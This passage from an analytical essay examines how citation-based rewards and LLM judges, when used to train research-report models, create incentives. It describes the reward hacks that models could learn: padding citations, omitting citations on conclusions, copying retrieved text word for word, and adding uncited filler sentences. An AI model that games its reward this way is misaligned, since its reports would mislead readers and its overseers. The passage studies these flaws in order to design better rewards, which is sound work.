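| All three | 100% | 1.00 | 0.50 |

With the pooled reward, the model does best by always citing everything that might be relevant. Under ALCE's rules, citing extra snippets just in case gains almost nothing, because each useless citation lowers precision. If every claim in a report were like this one, citing all three snippets would add 0.06 to the total pooled reward, about twenty times the gain from the layout term. Real models can read the snippets before citing them, so they should rarely be this uncertain.

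The judge's instructions are lenient. "Fully supported" requires only that the snippets support most of the statement. "Partially supported" covers statements in which a small portion is missing from the snippets or contradicts them. For "Harlow's enrolment doubled because it relaxed its entry criteria", the sources support both facts but not the causal link. A judge would probably choose one of these two labels, so the sentence would get an F1 of at least 2/3. Its pooled score in *DeepScholar-Bench* would be 0.

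Uncited sentences also affect the average, because a sentence gets an F1 of 1 if the judge decides it needs no citation. A report with 20 claims and a mean F1 of 0.7 could raise its mean to 0.8 by adding ten transitional sentences. ALCE has the opposite fault, since it gives every uncited sentence a recall of 0.

### What strict per-citation rewards would encourage

Leung and colleagues study judges for a reward that scores each pair of claim and citation separately, so strict per-citation rewards are a realistic option. Suppose the reward is the share of citations that support their sentence by themselves. The table shows the scores for four ways of reporting the same two trials. Review A gives both enrolment figures.

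| Text | Citations that suffice alone | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Harlow enrolled 412 patients [1]. Denby enrolled 280 [2]. | 2 of 2 | 1 |
| The same, followed by "Harlow was the larger trial [1][2]." | 2 of 4 | 0.5 |
| The same, with the last sentence uncited | 2 of 2 | 1 |
| Harlow was the larger trial [A]. | 1 of 1 | 1 |

This reward discourages padding with irrelevant links, which lower the share. But it also halves the score when a model adds a correct, fully cited comparison. The model can avoid the loss by omitting the comparison, removing its citations, or citing one source that covers both trials. Citing a review instead of the two trial reports makes checking easier for the reader, though the review may have copied a figure wrongly.

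The other parts of a reward can outweigh this pressure. Zhu and colleagues generate an average of seven criteria per question, and 41.6% of these criteria test reasoning such as comparison or synthesis. If the seven had equal weights, fully satisfying one would add 0.5/7, or about 0.071, to the total reward. If they replaced their pooled check with a strict one, a comparison whose F1 fell from 1 to 0 would lower the total reward for a 40-claim report by 0.2 × 0.6/40 = 0.003.

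A model trained this way would still gain by writing comparisons. It would gain slightly more by leaving them uncited if the judge thought they needed no citation. The existing instructions are unclear about this because they require citations for comparisons but exempt summaries that follow cited claims, and "Harlow was the larger trial" is both a comparison and a summary. The strict check would therefore most likely produce a report that cites the plain facts but not the conclusions drawn from them.

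### Evidence from training

The incentives described above are predictions about training, derived from the formulas. The ablations that Zhu and colleagues emphasise test how they built the training questions and criteria. To measure the effect of pooling, researchers would need to train the same model twice with different citation checks, then count the unnecessary citations and the jointly supported sentences.

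In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) trained a research model with separate rewards for format, searching and citations. Zhu and colleagues adapted their own citation reward from the one in *DR Tulu*. During training, another language model compared several responses to the same question and wrote new scoring criteria. Some of these were negative criteria, which penalised tricks that raise the reward without improving the answer. Shao and colleagues give the example of copying retrieved text word for word to get high citation precision.

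They present copying as something such criteria can catch, and don't say how often it happened. A copied sentence passes both a separate and a pooled check. Copying is especially attractive under a strict separate check, where text from a single source is the safest thing to write.

Negative criteria could also penalise padding, but they work best while the habit they target is still uncommon. After each round, Shao and colleagues discard any criterion on which all the responses scored the same, since it can't distinguish between them. If every response to a question copies its sources or pads its citations, they discard the criterion against that habit.

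Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of scientific questions, from 72.3 to 88.3. That score combines citation precision and recall with measures of the answers' content, so it doesn't show whether the number of unnecessary citations changed.

The closest measurement of a gap between reward and quality is still the best-of-four experiment by Gao and colleagues, which involved selecting among finished answers, with no training. Training against the same judge could widen the gap, because the model can learn which errors the judge accepts.

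### Testing the judges that supply the reward

Whichever scheme a reward uses, it relies on a judge that makes mistakes. Leung and colleagues tested eight judges on a long report covering 25 topics, from calculus to beekeeping. They deliberately added false facts and misleading citations, then divided the report into 624 pairs of claim and citation. Each judge made 1,248 decisions, two for each pair: whether the source was relevant to the claim and whether it supported the facts.

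Six language models proposed the reference labels, and a human reviewed every label, looking more closely at the 378 decisions on which the models disagreed. Many of the disagreements about relevance involved sources that were on topic but contradicted the claim.

By the final labels, 79.3% of the sources were relevant but only 18.4% supported their claims. The paper is inconsistent about whether the researchers altered about 60% of the claims or left most of them unaltered. Either way, the source probably failed to support the claim in more than half of the unaltered pairs too. Checking each source separately may be part of the reason, since a source that covers only half of a correct claim counts as not supporting it.

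The main measure is F1 for the "pass" label, which hides the direction of a judge's errors. Two judges can have the same F1 when one accepts too much and the other too little. However, the direction can be worked out from the published F1, Cohen's kappa and the true pass rate. If g is the true pass rate and q is the share of pairs that the judge passes, then

q = g(F1 − κ) / (κ − F1 + 2g(1 − κ))

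Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, has an F1 of 0.700 and a kappa of 0.322 on relevance. With g = 0.793, these scores give q = 0.43, so it passed only 43% of the pairs when 79% should have passed.

The table applies the same calculation to every judge. "Drift" is the judge's pass rate minus the true pass rate, in percentage points, so a negative number means the judge was too strict. The calculated figures should be accurate to about a point.

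| Judge | Relevance: F1 | Relevance: drift | Support: F1 | Support: drift | Supported claims rejected (%) | Unsupported claims accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.866 | −17 | 0.750 | −4 | 32 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.700 | −36 | 0.726 | −5 | 37 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.823 | −21 | 0.724 | +4 | 19 | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.908 | −9 | 0.710 | −2 | 33 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.746 | −29 | 0.708 | +5 | 20 | 10 |
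| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.888 | −7 | 0.671 | +8 | 18 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.819 | −22 | 0.670 | −7 | 45 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.851 | −19 | 0.649 | −7 | 47 | 2 |

All eight judges were too strict on relevance. They probably marked some sources as irrelevant because those sources contradicted the claim, the same confusion that caused disagreement among the models that proposed the labels. On factual support, five judges were too strict and three were too lenient.

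GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro have almost the same F1 on support (0.671 and 0.670), but they make different errors. GPT-5.4-mini accepted 14% of unsupported claims and rejected 18% of supported ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 2% and rejected 45%. Used as a training reward, GPT-5.4-mini would reward more unsupported claims. Gemini 3.1 Pro would withhold the reward from almost half of the supported claims, which could push a model towards copying if copied sentences are the ones that reliably pass.

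Leung and colleagues conclude that an expensive judge isn't necessary. GPT-5-mini had the highest F1 on relevance at roughly a twentieth of the cost of Claude Opus 4.6. On support, the confidence intervals of all eight judges overlap. This is reasonable evidence against paying more by default, but the rankings have two problems.

A high F1 for relevance is easy to get here because 79.3% of the sources were relevant. A program that answered "relevant" every time would have an F1 of 0.885, and only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4-mini beat that. The judges do distinguish relevant sources from irrelevant ones, though, since their kappas range from 0.32 to 0.64 and the program's would be 0.

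GPT-5-mini came first on relevance and Claude Opus 4.6 on support, but both also had an advantage, because they are the only two of the eight models that helped propose the labels. The researchers argue that this doesn't explain their findings, because a human decided the disputed cases. On those cases, GPT-5-mini still led on relevance, with an F1 of 0.832, but GPT-5.4-mini led on support, with 0.780.

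The benchmark also tests only one source at a time. A judge that does well on it could still fail to combine two sources, or accept a false link between them, so its results are a poor guide for choosing the judge in a pooled reward.

Leung and colleagues cite mixed evidence on whether a biased judge does lasting harm in training. In a 2026 study by Mahmoud and colleagues, models trained with weak judges improved on the reward, but stronger judges didn't confirm the gains. Burns and colleagues found in 2023 that a strong model can still improve under a weaker supervisor if the supervisor's signal points in the right direction. Neither result is specific to citations.
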